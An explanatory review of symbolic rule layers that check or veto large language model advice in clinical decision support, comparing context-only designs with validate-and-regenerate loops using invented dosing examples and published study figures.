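# Symbolic validation and veto as a safety layer for large language models in clinical decision support

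## What is a symbolic layer, and why put one around a clinical language model?

Symbolic validation uses a separate program to check the advice an AI system gives clinicians. The program compares the advice with medical knowledge that people have written down explicitly, such as a rule that a certain drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and reports any conflict. If the program can also keep the advice from reaching the clinician, it has a veto. Researchers have begun to build such checks around large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, because these models produce fluent medical advice that is sometimes wrong, and nothing guarantees that they will avoid a given mistake.

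Clinical decision support is any software that gives health professionals information or recommendations to help them make decisions about a patient. The term covers both an alert about two interacting drugs and a chatbot's answer to a physician who has typed in a case and asked what to do next.

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. It learns a great deal of medicine in the process, but that knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, where nobody can look up a fact, correct it or check that nothing is missing. False statements in the model's output also sound as confident as true ones. These are usually called hallucinations. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a response that seems convincing but is factually incorrect. Its medical examples include 2,000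 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache (a dosage error) and the acne drug isotretinoin for a pregnant patient (a missed contraindication). The paper also counts answers that omit a critical step or safeguard, which slightly stretches the term because an omission states nothing false.

### How often the advice could do harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurement so far in *First, do NOHARM*. They built 100 test cases from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care physician writes to a specialist about a patient. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm would come from taking or omitting them. The team then tested 20 recent language models on these cases, along with four clinical products that search medical sources before answering.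 An error counted as potentially severe only if all three raters had independently called it severe.

The best system made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases, and the worst in 24.6%. More than four in five of these errors were omissions.

These figures describe the harm that could result if a clinician followed the advice to the letter and did nothing else, not how often patients were injured. Wu and colleagues concede that their automatic grader was strict and often scored an action as omitted when the answer merely implied it. Doing nothing for any patient carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than every model. In a randomized part of the same work, 101 generalist physicians wrote better management plans with AI help than with conventional resources alone. The argument for a safety layer therefore has to be that a useful model still makes some dangerous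 errors, and that someone or something should catch them.

Newer models have not solved the problem. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tested 20 models on the narrower task of deciding, from a summary of a patient's symptoms and history, whether the clinician should act beyond routine care at this visit. The top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, missed 1.9% of the serious cases and flagged 27.7% of the benign ones as serious. The patients are synthetic and the benchmark's developer sells clinical software, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They still show that a low miss rate can come with many false alarms, which is a problem for any system that sorts safe from unsafe, including rule checkers.

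At present the main safeguard is the clinician who reads the answer. Wu and colleagues argue that this safeguard is weaker than it looks. Clinicians are short of time, and people tend to accept the output of a machine that is usually right (automation bias), so better models may make the remaining errors harder to spot. An automated check is appealing because it runs on every answer and isn't affected by fatigue.

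### What the layer consists of

"Symbolic" means that the knowledge takes the form of discrete statements, which people can read and a computer can apply by a fixed procedure. The symbolic layer is the part of the system that holds these statements and runs alongside the language model. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure has reduced kidney function, and someone proposes amiloride, a diuretic of the potassium-sparing type. Each of the usual materials can carry part of what a checker needs to know:

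- An if-then rule ties a condition to a conclusion. If kidney function is reduced, then avoid potassium-sparing diuretics.
- An ontology is a formal vocabulary that fixes what terms mean and how they relate. It can record that amiloride is a potassium-sparing diuretic, so that a rule about the class also covers the drug. SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, does this sort of work in Britain's National Health Service. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links many vocabularies to one another, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" lead to the same concept.
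- A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of three-part links, such as *amiloride – can cause – high blood potassium*.
- A logic program combines facts and rules with an engine that works out what follows from them. From the class of the drug, the patient's kidney results and the rule above, it derives that this patient should not get amiloride, and it can list the steps.
- A coded guideline puts a published clinical guideline into a form that a computer can run. In type 2 diabetes, for instance: metformin first, and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor (a drug that slows the digestion of starch) only as the second line.

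Coding a guideline as rules means working out cases and knowledge that the guideline leaves unstated. Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010), in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, used that diabetes recommendation as their example. A patient may be at the first or second line of treatment, and the physician may prescribe metformin, the inhibitor or something else, which makes six situations. Three of them call for a criticism, each worded differently because the physician has made a different mistake. Guidelines also leave out what every doctor knows, for example that lowering the dose of a badly tolerated drug is reasonable to try. Lamy and colleagues had to add eight such unwritten recommendations before their program could judge prescriptions sensibly. They tested the result on more than 2,000 constructed cases, with the guideline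 as the standard of correctness, so the test showed that the rules were faithful to the guideline but could not show that patients would do better.

### From giving advice to checking it

Rule-based medical programs are decades older than language models. The early ones, known as expert systems, acted as consultants that took in data about a patient, asked questions and produced advice. MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s, recommended treatment for serious infections. *ONCOCIN* (Shortliffe, 1981) describes a rule-based assistant for physicians treating cancer with chemotherapy.

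*Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (Van der Lei, 1991) describes an evaluation in which eight infectious-disease specialists found MYCIN's treatment of meningitis acceptable in 65% of cases. They accepted the treatments suggested by their own colleagues on the panel in only 43 to 63%. Clinicians were still reluctant to bring such software into their practices, apparently for reasons other than bad advice.

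Perry Miller, an anesthesiologist at Yale, reversed this arrangement with his ATTENDING system. The physician first drew up a plan for anesthetizing a patient, and the program then critiqued it. *ATTENDING* (1983) describes how the program explored the possible approaches for that patient, weighed their risks and benefits using rules of thumb, and wrote its critique in ordinary prose. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), Miller objected that older systems in effect tried to tell physicians how to practice medicine, and he expected critiquing to avoid social, medical and legal problems. This was an argument about acceptance rather than a finding, and he made it while ATTENDING was still an experimental teaching tool for anesthesia residents.

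Van der Lei's program, HyperCritic, used the electronic records that Dutch general practitioners were already keeping to comment on their treatment of high blood pressure, so physicians no longer had to submit anything. The amiloride rule above is one of HyperCritic's. When the program found a raised creatinine level, a sign of declining kidney function, it warned against potassium-sparing diuretics and told the physician to reconsider.

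Van der Lei compared HyperCritic with eight physicians who reviewed the same records. When the program endorsed a comment on a patient's care, the majority opinion agreed 94% of the time, a higher rate than any of the eight physicians reached. But it missed 142 of the 260 accepted comments. Many of those were outside the area its designers had chosen to cover, while others were missed because it lacked the necessary rules. For example, one patient had recently suffered a severe blow to the head, which can temporarily raise blood pressure, but HyperCritic had no rule connecting the two. Van der Lei wanted the program's criticisms to be reliable because physicians resent a program that repeatedly makes wrong comments, and he expected that making it catch more would also make it wrong more often.

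*Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* describes DiscovErr, a system that compares the care of people with type 2 diabetes against a guideline. Two diabetes experts both judged 89% of its comments to be important.

Critiquing systems are the ancestors of today's validator, which checks a language model's output against the rules and returns pass, violation or cannot tell. The plan under review now comes from a model instead of a physician. Miller's physician could carry on with the plan despite the critique, but a validator with a veto can block the output, have the model try again (regeneration) or, if nothing passes, give no answer and hand the case to a person (abstention). A context-only layer has none of these powers. It supplies the rules or facts to the model as extra material, and the user receives whatever the model then produces.

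Van der Lei's trade-off also applies to the validator, with higher stakes. A missed error is a wrong or harmful output that the validator passes, and a false veto is an output that was right for the patient but that the validator rejects. Clinicians saw HyperCritic's unwelcome comments, but they may never see an output that the validator rejects.

### Why combine the two

The argument for pairing models with rules is that they fail in different places. Rules give the same verdict on the same coded facts every time, and anyone who doubts a verdict can read the rule behind it. But rules need coded facts, and much medical information isn't coded. HyperCritic could use only coded data, but much of the patient history in the Dutch records was free text, and the records rarely gave the physician's reason for a prescription in a form a program could use. Lamy and colleagues had the same problem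 almost twenty years later. Information about how well a patient had tolerated a drug, or whether it had worked, was usually missing from the record or available only in notes, so they added dialog boxes to ask the doctor.

Language models handle free text easily but lack repeatability. When Wu and colleagues made changes to their cases that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right recommendation, such as adding an item to the medical history, every model performed worse. A model can get one case right and a clinically identical one wrong, and there is no rule to inspect afterwards.

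A combined system can use the model to read text and the rules to check the result. The rules need structured facts, so an extraction step has to produce them from free text such as a clinical note or a model's answer. This step is the weak point of the design, because if a language model does the extraction and misreads the note, the rules will be applied correctly to the wrong patient facts.

Rules are also not the only possible checker. A second language model could do the job, and it would need no extraction and no hand-written knowledge. Wu and colleagues tried this and found that models did better at reviewing another model's answer than at reviewing their own, although the gain depended on having a strong model do the final review. I̶n̶

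 favor of explicit knowledge there is some indirect evidence from Farrow and colleagues. They had three language models grade pairs of answers, one correct and one hallucinated, against written criteria, and measured how reliably the correct answer scored higher. With general criteria, the result depended heavily on which model did the grading. With criteria that named specific medical facts, the difference between graders shrank. When the team took the fact-checking criteria out again, the score on the hardest pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.66, where 0.5 means no discrimination at all, mainly because far more pairs ended in a tie. Grading benchmark answers is not the same as guarding a live system, so this carries over to rule checkers only by analogy. The analogy cuts both ways, too, since written criteria did worst on errors that their writers had not anticipated.

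### What "neuro-symbolic" means

Neuro-symbolic AI is the general name for systems that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge and reasoning, but there is no agreement on which systems qualify. Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues (2026), who advocate the approach, call its definition an open challenge in *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*. They do not decide whether a language model that draws on a knowledge graph should count, or even whether a language model might count on its own, since it already works with symbols of a kind.

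Reviewers need a more precise definition to decide which studies to include. In *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026) require a structured component, such as an ontology or a rule engine, that is active while the model produces its answer. The component may inform, constrain or verify the answer, or process it afterwards. They sort systems into four patterns by how much authority this component has. Searching ordinary text for relevant passages does not qualify. Mättas, Järv and Tammet use a stricter definition in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*. They count fetching information or calling an external tool only as related work, unless the model produces something formal, such as a database query or a program, that explicit operators then run or check.

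Gorenshtein and colleagues' definition of "neuro-symbolic" includes systems that look up facts in a knowledge graph and add them to the model's prompt, even though nothing in these systems can stop a wrong answer. A hospital assessing the safety of a product described as neuro-symbolic therefore still has to find out whether its symbolic layer can reject anything.

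## How does a layer that can reject an answer differ from one that only adds context?

A layer that can reject an answer acts after the model has written it, whereas a layer that only adds context acts beforehand. This difference is easy to see in the formulas that Gorenshtein and colleagues give for each of their four patterns.

In an invented case, an 84-year-old woman needs an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. Her kidney filtration rate is 24, compared with about 100 in a healthy young adult. The usual dose is 100 mg a day, but the label (also invented) allows at most 50 mg a day for anyone whose rate is below 30. The language model proposes 100 mg.

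### Four patterns and one overdose

In the formulas, x is the clinical input, here the woman's record and the doctor's question. N is the neural component, in practice the language model, so N(x) is the model's response. K is the knowledge component, the store of rules or facts. The sign ⊕ joins two pieces of text into one prompt.

Structured output is F₁(x) = Parse(N(x)). The model writes its answer in a fixed form, such as a record with one field for the drug and one for the daily dose, and a parser loads the record into a database or a knowledge graph. The parser may detect a missing dose field, but it does not check the dose against anything, so it loads the overdose of 100 into the database.

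Rule-guided generation is F₂(x) = N(x ⊕ R), where R is a set of rules taken from K. The prompt now includes the rule that patients with a filtration rate below 30 get at most 50 mg a day. The model will probably write 50 mg, but if it writes 100 mg, the doctor still receives that answer.

Knowledge retrieval is F₃(x) = N(x ⊕ Retrieve(x, K)). A search selects material that seems relevant to this patient, for instance by following links in a knowledge graph from the antibiotic to its dose limits. The model uses this material to write the answer, and again nothing checks the answer afterwards.

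In iterative validation, a constraint function C checks each candidate answer z and returns 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. The system releases only a candidate z\* that C accepts, which is written F₄(x) = z\*, where C(z\*) = 1. The 100 mg answer scores 0, so the model has to try again. If no attempt passes, the system abstains.

In the second and third formulas the outermost operation is N, so the rules only supply input and the model produces the final answer. This is why Gorenshtein and colleagues describe compliance with injected rules as probabilistic. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and picking among the likely ones. Putting the dose limit in the prompt shifts those probabilities, perhaps by a lot, but does not reduce the probability of "100" to zero. If a model's answer exceeded the limit in one case out of 100,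 a hospital that used it for 5,000 such patients a year should expect 50 overdoses among the answers, with nothing to mark them. Setting the model to always pick the most likely token makes its answers more repeatable, but if an overdose is the most likely answer for a patient, the model will give it every time.

The review ranks retrieval above rule guidance in symbolic authority, but its diagram places rule guidance further along the authority axis. The order hardly matters for safety because neither retrieval nor rule guidance can reject an answer.

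A layer can contain a lot of formal logic and still only add context. Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, built a system called VerClin that turns guidelines into executable conditions and exclusions. A deterministic program selects the guidelines that match the patient and rejects any with an exclusion that applies. Several model-based "specialists" then screen the matches, and GPT-5.2 receives the remaining guidance with an instruction to include it in the answer. According to the paper, "no constrained decoder, output checker, or retry loop" enforces this instruction, so VerClin can reject a guideline but not the model's answer.

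C(z) = 1 means only that an answer satisfies the coded rules, not that it is safe. If nobody has coded a rule for this antibiotic, or if the extraction step misreads the woman's filtration rate as 42, the 100 mg dose passes. C must also return 0 or 1 even when her record contains no recent kidney result, so the designers have to decide in advance whether missing data counts as a pass or a rejection. VerClin's reasoner is better equipped for this because it can label a condition as established, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown. A matched guideline stays in place if an exclusion is unknown, but becomes unresolved if the evidence about the exclusion conflicts.

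### What "authority" can mean

A single scale of authority hides several different powers. A layer may have one of them without the others:

| Power | What happens to the 100 mg recommendation | What the doctor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | It goes through with an objection attached | The model's answer and the objection |
| Block | It goes no further | No recommendation, perhaps a notice |
| Demand a new answer | It goes back to the model, usually with the reason | A later answer, if one passes |
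| Substitute | The layer replaces it with 50 mg | The layer's answer |
| Abstain | The system gives up on the case | A referral, for instance to a pharmacist |

Miller's critiquing program could criticize but not block. The four formulas don't cover a system that checks an answer and then shows the doctor both the answer and the verdict, because it withholds nothing. Blocking alone is not enough either, because the doctor still has a patient to treat. Something has to follow the block, such as a new attempt, a substitute or a referral.

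Substitution requires the most detailed rules. The layer can reject 100 mg using only an upper limit, but to replace it with 50 mg, it needs rules to establish that 50 mg would work and that a different antibiotic wouldn't be better. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy for acting by trial and error, uses a similar technique called shielding. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that shielding uses symbolic logic to override an unsafe action that the policy proposes. The survey also distinguishes verification (proving that a system follows a rule) from traceability (recording how it reached a decision) and correction (changing what it does). Vendors could easily blur these distinctions. VerClin traces a piece of guidance in detail back to its source and to the patient's data, which helps someone investigate a bad answer but does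 not stop it.

When the layer checks an answer also matters. Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, had language models write artificial lung-cancer records as training data for other models. A program checked each record for complete fields, at least one recognized SNOMED CT term and consistent staging (a cancer that has spread to distant organs has to be stage IV). They distinguish a filter, which sorts through output that already exists, from a gate, which admits each record to the collection only if it passes the checks. They say a filter is wasteful because everything has to be generated first, but their own gate had the same problem, since it discarded 172 of the 512 records the models wrote. The distinction still matters for clinical advice, because a filter would check answers that doctors had already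 read, and only a gate could keep the overdose from reaching the doctor.

The oncology gate could only block artificial records, not send them back for correction. That is reasonable when another record can replace the blocked one, but a doctor can't replace a difficult patient with an easier one.

Of its 172 rejections, 148 came from the check for complete fields and 24 from the vocabulary check. The staging rules, the only part that involved clinical logic, rejected nothing further because the one model that broke them had already failed on incomplete fields. A vendor's count of outputs stopped by a clinical rule layer may likewise include many that broke no clinical rule, so it is worth asking for a breakdown by type of check.

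### Forbidding tokens, and taking the decision away from the model

Constrained decoding, one of two designs that fit the taxonomy badly, works while the model is writing. The model gives each possible next token i a score sᵢ, and the token's probability is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens j. Before the model picks a token, a separate program changes the score of every forbidden one to minus infinity. This makes its probability zero, so the model can't pick it, as it still could if the prompt only told it not to.

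Gorenshtein and colleagues list one system of this kind, which prevents a model from naming invalid medications. Their definition of rule-guided generation would cover it, since it includes rules that constrain "input or output spaces", but their formula N(x ⊕ R) would not, because the prohibition isn't in the prompt. They also describe retrieval as setting the constraint during generation, but retrieved text enters the prompt beforehand, so the description fits constrained decoding much better.

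Constrained decoding can forbid a drug name more easily than a dose. Banning "100" would also ban the correct dose for someone with healthy kidneys, and it wouldn't stop the model from recommending two 50 mg tablets. Challa and colleagues note that constrained decoding checks individual tokens, whereas a staging rule relates several fields of a record. This limit seems to apply only to the simple version of constrained decoding. If the model fills in a form whose earlier fields already hold the drug and the filtration rate, a program can work out the permitted doses before the model reaches the dose field. Challa and colleagues propose moving their vocabulary and staging checks into decoding. They expect this to yield more usable records, though not more valid ones than the gate already lets through.

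Delegation goes further and takes the dosing decision away from the model. The model reads the record and passes the drug and the filtration rate to a dosing program, which looks up the limit and returns 50 mg. The model never recommends 100 mg, so there is nothing to veto. Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda (2026) explain why this is attractive. A language model can find out that a trial reports a drug to be effective and that there are signals of psychiatric side effects. They argue that an explicit procedure can show in a traceable way why the side effects should outweigh the effectiveness for one patient and not for another, and that a language model can't.

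Models can also prepare the rules. *Critique of impure reason* illustrates a framework in which a medical language model extracts diagnostic rules from clinical algorithms, and a symbolic component receives them along with the patient's case. If the model also reads the patient's notes, the design depends on it for both the rules and the facts of the case.

The taxonomy counts delegation as structured output because that category includes systems in which the model passes structured facts to a symbolic reasoner. The category therefore ranks lowest in authority even though it includes engines that make the whole decision as well as parsers that accept anything. Delegation is still weakest at extraction, since a filtration rate misread as 42 would lead to the 100 mg dose again.

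### Proof rules inside a prompt

*Ensuring Inferential Reliability in Clinical LLMs* (2026) presents ISA (Informatore Scientifico Artificiale), a system that could easily be mistaken for a layer that rejects answers. ISA instructs Google's Gemini 3.5 to use only knowledge from official drug package leaflets and to reason by the rules of a sequent-style tableau. This formal proof system proves a conclusion by assuming the opposite and showing that every way of making that assumption true leads to a contradiction.

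In the kidney case, let k mean "kidney function is poor" and f mean "the full dose is acceptable". The premises are k and "if k, then not f". The proof of "not f" starts by assuming f alongside both premises. The if-then premise can be true in two ways, so the proof splits into two branches. One branch adds "not k", which contradicts k, and the other adds "not f", which contradicts f. Both branches end in a contradiction, so the full dose is not acceptable. Cuconato (2026), in *Sequent-style tableaux for first-order logic*, writes out proofs of this type in full so that a reader can check each step mechanically.

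A program could also check the derivations. ISA's abstract describes them as "formally verifiable" but mentions no program outside the model that verifies them. As described, ISA is rule-guided generation, N(x ⊕ R), with rules of logic added to the rules about drugs. According to the abstract, the proof system also confines every inference to concepts in the premises, which makes unsupported reasoning easy to spot. This holds for derivations that obey the proof system, but a model can also write a line that looks like a proof step and isn't one, and someone then has to notice the error.

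The evaluation of ISA does not show how often that happens. Twenty-six pharmacy students compared ISA with unconstrained chatbots on a clinical pharmacology case and rated it higher for inferential rigor, transparency, clinical reliability and perceived safety. Students' impressions of rigor are weak evidence that the steps are valid. A similar question applies to *Logic Sketch Prompting (LSP)* (2025), which describes its method as deterministic and tests it on two tasks about drug rules, because the method is a way of writing prompts.

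An outside checker at least makes it possible to count the failures. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to write proofs that a program called Athena could verify. The best model, Gemini 3.1, solved 6 of 50 problems. GPT-5.2 solved 3, Gemini 3 solved 1 and the others solved none. A reader who saw only the models' confident proofs would not have guessed these scores. The scores are weak evidence of ISA's own error rate, though, because the task used a Hilbert calculus, in which proofs are much harder to write than in a tableau, and newer models have appeared since.

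*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) reverses ISA's arrangement. A tableau procedure runs as a separate program over a set of medication-safety rules, and the language model judges only individual facts, such as whether Valium carries a risk of dependence. When the researchers added some deliberately wrong rules, the model's judgments contradicted the conclusions of those rules, and the program marked the conclusions as contested and kept reasoning with the rest. The logic in this design is dependable, but the accuracy of the facts depends on the model.

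### The case for only adding context

A layer that cannot reject anything may still be the better choice. Its first advantage is coverage. A validator can apply only the rules that someone has coded. In Gorenshtein and colleagues' review, the rule engines held 50 to 100 rules, while the largest knowledge graphs had more than 1.5 million nodes. Retrieval can also give the model a guideline paragraph that nobody has turned into a rule.

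Coverage matters most for omissions, the most common kind of severe error in Wu and colleagues' tests. A validator that looks for conflicts cannot flag a missing urgent test unless someone has written a rule that requires it. A reminder in the prompt can help. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed case of a 52-year-old man who has chest tightness on exertion and asks whether he can go home. His first tests are reassuring, but he recently took a 13-hour flight and has a sore calf, which together could indicate a blood clot. VerClin adds a rank for the seriousness of the risk to a rank for the strength of the match, and presents the guidance in that order. A weakly matched but critical condition therefore comes ahead of a strongly matched minor one. The layer can raise the possibility of a clot without deciding whether the man has one.

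Adding context has produced large measured gains. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) tested a framework that retrieves guideline knowledge on 301 questions. The framework cut omissions of required knowledge from 16.3% to 5.3% and conflicts from 16.3% to 2.7%. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' chats with AI, Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 41.2 at its default setting, 69.9 with ordinary text retrieval and 74.4 with their system, VerClin, so most of the gain came with ordinary retrieval. They drew the guidelines from benchmark material and refined VerClin on failures from the target benchmarks, so, as they acknowledge, its scores reflect a system fitted to those benchmarks rather than performance on new cases.

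A layer that only adds context is also usually faster, because the model writes only one answer. Some retrieval systems in the review responded in 1.2 to 6.5 seconds, but one that searched a very large graph took about 70 seconds, which is within the 2-to-88-second range of systems that validate answers.

The rule doesn't fit every patient. Suppose the woman's infection is about to kill her, and a specialist wants to start with one high dose and then reduce it. A model given both the dose limit and the specialist's note can recommend this and mention the risk to her kidneys. A validator whose rule contains no such exception will reject the plan every time the model proposes it. Gorenshtein and colleagues call this symbolic brittleness, and they expect it in edge cases, with new therapies and when guidelines change.

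### How models use the context they get

The same freedom lets a model ignore a rule that does apply, and several 2026 experiments give some idea of how often this happens.

The most favorable result for adding context comes from *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian national rules on matters such as subsidized medicines, billing and vaccination. Each model answered every question twice, first without and then with the exact clause that settles the answer. In 791 pairs of answers, the model got at least one wrong. In 684 of these, it was wrong without the clause and right with it. It was wrong both times in 81 pairs, and in 26 it was right without the clause but wrong with it. The models therefore gave 107 wrong answers when they had the clause, about 3% of all pairs. Epstein wrote the answer key himself and no second clinician has reviewed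 it, so some of the 107 may be faults in the key. On the other hand, he gave each model only the right clause, which he describes as retrieval at its best.

Real prompts may contain both an old recommendation and its replacement. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the earlier recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, but it included the whole revision in only 77.9%. The 91.6% figure is the relevant one for safety, since an answer can miss part of a revision and still be clinically correct. Another language model graded the answers. Two clinicians also assessed 300 responses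 from a much smaller model, in a sample enriched for validation, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete responses to be clinically incorrect.

Zeng and colleagues also tried telling the smaller model to give priority to the revised evidence. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of fully updated answers barely changed, and the model could still ignore the instruction.

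Even the order of the material can change a model's answer. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open-weight models (which anyone can download) two documents, one correct and one contradicting it. When they swapped the order of the documents without changing any medical facts, between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers changed, depending on the model.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), giving models guidelines substantially improved their adherence to them, but short structured excerpts worked better than whole guidelines. A full guideline covers several patient groups, levels of severity and lines of treatment, and the parts that don't apply to the patient can distract the model, especially a small one. For the woman with the infection, the prompt would include a dosing table covering every level of kidney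 function, and the model would have to pick the right row.

The effect of added context can also vary by model. When Challa and colleagues added research abstracts to the prompts for their artificial cancer records, the share of Llama-3.3-70B's records that passed the gate rose from 87.5% to 100%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 100%. The share fell from 22.9% to 13.8% for ClinicalCamel-70B, a model trained on medical text, and nearly half of its outputs no longer contained any recognizable clinical terms.

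A model may also follow each piece of supplied guidance but in the wrong order. Saxena and Gaur (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation*, give the example of a system that recommends cognitive behavioral therapy before anyone has assessed the patient's risk or made a diagnosis. They argue that access to the guideline is necessary but not sufficient. Their remedy reorders the retrieved material to match the clinical workflow, so it too works by improving the input.

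These experiments measure different things, so their results can't be combined into one rate at which models disregard context. They suggest that the rate depends on the model, what else is in the prompt and how the prompt is arranged. A hospital that measures a rate of 1% with one model can't assume the rate will stay that low after the next software update, although the validator's rules stay the same when the model changes.

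A designer can use both, putting the dose limit in the prompt and checking the answer. Iterative validation does something similar whenever it rejects an answer, because the model's next attempt is N(x ⊕ errors), where the input is the original x with the errors the validator found attached. The model may fail to correct those errors, just as it may fail to follow a rule in the prompt, so C has to test the new answer from scratch.

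## How does a validate-and-regenerate loop work, step by step?

Gorenshtein and colleagues present iterative validation as a short algorithm. The model writes a draft, and a verifier checks it. If the draft fails, the model writes a new one from the original input and the verifier's list of errors. After T failed checks, the system abstains.

The algorithm is only eight lines long because most of the processing happens inside one command, Verify. Before a program can apply a rule to an English sentence, it has to determine what the sentence recommends, translate the terms into codes and look up the patient's data.

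### From a sentence to a verdict

The invented antibiotic from the kidney case ("drug A" from here on) has a rule short enough to run by hand:

(drug = A and filtration rate < 30) → daily dose ≤ 50 mg

The arrow means "if, then". Suppose the model's draft for the 84-year-old woman reads "Start drug A, 50 mg twice a day." The extraction step has to find the drug, the size of each dose and the number of doses a day, then multiply to get the daily total, 2 × 50 = 100 mg. A program that compared only the first number, 50, with the limit would miss this overdose.

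Extraction is easier if the model fills in a form instead of writing prose. In an investment-advice example from Leanpub's *LLM Logic Guardrails*, a self-published programming chapter, the model returns a structured record, which a program in the logic language Prolog then tests. Extraction from free text is harder because one answer may contain several recommendations. *A multimodal multi-agent LLM framework for identifying key drivers of sleep disorders* describes a system that splits each answer into individual claims, checks every claim against statistics from the dataset, and sends back the unsupported ones with a note of the evidence they lack. Its checker is another AI agent, but a rule engine would also need the answer split into claims.

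The next step maps terms to codes, because the draft may use a brand name for drug A and the hospital's laboratory may file the kidney result under a local abbreviation. *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes LabBridge, a system for the laboratory half of this problem. LabBridge matches Chinese and English test names to LOINC, an international catalogue of codes for laboratory tests. For example, it has to tell "Ca" (calcium) from "CA" (cancer antigen). The task is hard for people too. Two trained annotators agreed on only 63.4% of the codes, mostly because they differed on details such as serum versus plasma, and a senior physician had to settle the disagreements.

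LabBridge is a validate-and-regenerate loop. It checks whether each proposed code has the right format and exists in the catalogue. If a code fails either check, LabBridge returns the error to the model. With the best model, 90% of test names received the right code in both languages. Some of the other 10% may have gone to an expert as unresolved, but a real code for the wrong test would pass both checks.

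The validator then needs the woman's filtration rate, which it should get from her record, not from the model's draft. In the Leanpub example, the model fills in a form that includes the client's age, and one rule caps risky assets for clients over 65. If the model wrote 60 for a client of 72, the rule would not apply. A clinical validator that relied on the model's summary of the patient would have the same flaw.

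With a coded draft and a coded fact, the test itself is trivial. The rule gives these verdicts on six possible drafts:

| Draft | Filtration rate on record | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, 50 mg twice a day | 24 | Violation | 100 mg a day is over the limit |
| Drug A, 50 mg once a day | 24 | Pass | The dose is within the limit |
| Drug A, 100 mg once a day | 62 | Pass | The limit does not apply |
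| Drug A, 100 mg once a day | None | Cannot tell | The verdict depends on the missing result |
| Drug A, 50 mg once a day | None | Pass | The dose is within the limit at any rate |
| Another antibiotic, any dose | 24 | Pass | The rule covers only drug A |

The fourth row needs a third verdict, and code that lacks one can easily let such a draft through without the programmer noticing. In the Leanpub code, the rule about older clients first looks up the client's age. If the age is missing, the look-up fails, the rule reports no error, and the advice passes. By contrast, AnemiaCare HD, a GPT-based tool for dosing an anemia drug in dialysis patients, makes no recommendation unless it has all six required values, including the hemoglobin level and the current dose, according to *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*. This policy is safer, but for drug A it would also hold back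 the draft in the fifth row, where the missing result makes no difference.

"Cannot tell" also needs a different response from "violation". The model can correct a dose by redrafting, but redrafting can't supply the result of a kidney test that nobody has done, so the system should ask for the test or hand the case to a person.

### Trying again, and when to stop

When a draft violates a rule, the loop adds the validator's message to the next prompt. The Leanpub program collects every violation before it replies, so the model can address them all in one attempt. An ordinary Prolog query might stop at the first. Gorenshtein and colleagues' algorithm passes on only the errors from the latest draft. It doesn't prevent the model from reintroducing the first problem while fixing the second, which is one more reason to apply every rule to every draft.

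The limit T has to be a small number in practice. LabBridge allows five cycles and then logs the test name for an expert. (The published algorithm has a small flaw here. After the last failed check the model writes one more draft, which the verifier never sees.)

Ordinary program code should count the attempts and decide which answers to accept. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) explains that a loop written only as prompt instructions relies on the model to track its progress and determine when it has finished. In the paper's system, the model can propose answers but cannot accept them. The code also saves every prompt, raw response, extracted answer, verdict, model setting and running time before making the next call. A clinical log would also need the patient facts and the version of the rules, because both may have changed by the time someone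 investigates a bad answer.

### What the loop does to the error rate

Suppose that 10% of the model's drafts are wrong, and that the validator rejects 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones. These numbers are invented, but they are convenient for seeing how the parts interact. For 1,000 patients, the first round goes like this:

| | Right drafts | Wrong drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
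| Rejected | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Released | 855 | 20 | 875 |

The validator rejects 125 of 1,000 drafts, or 12.5%. Of these rejections, 45 (36%) are false vetoes. The validator rejects only one correct draft in 20, but false vetoes make up a large share of rejections because there are nine times as many correct drafts as wrong ones. Of the 875 released answers, 20 (2.3%) are wrong, compared with 10% of drafts before validation.

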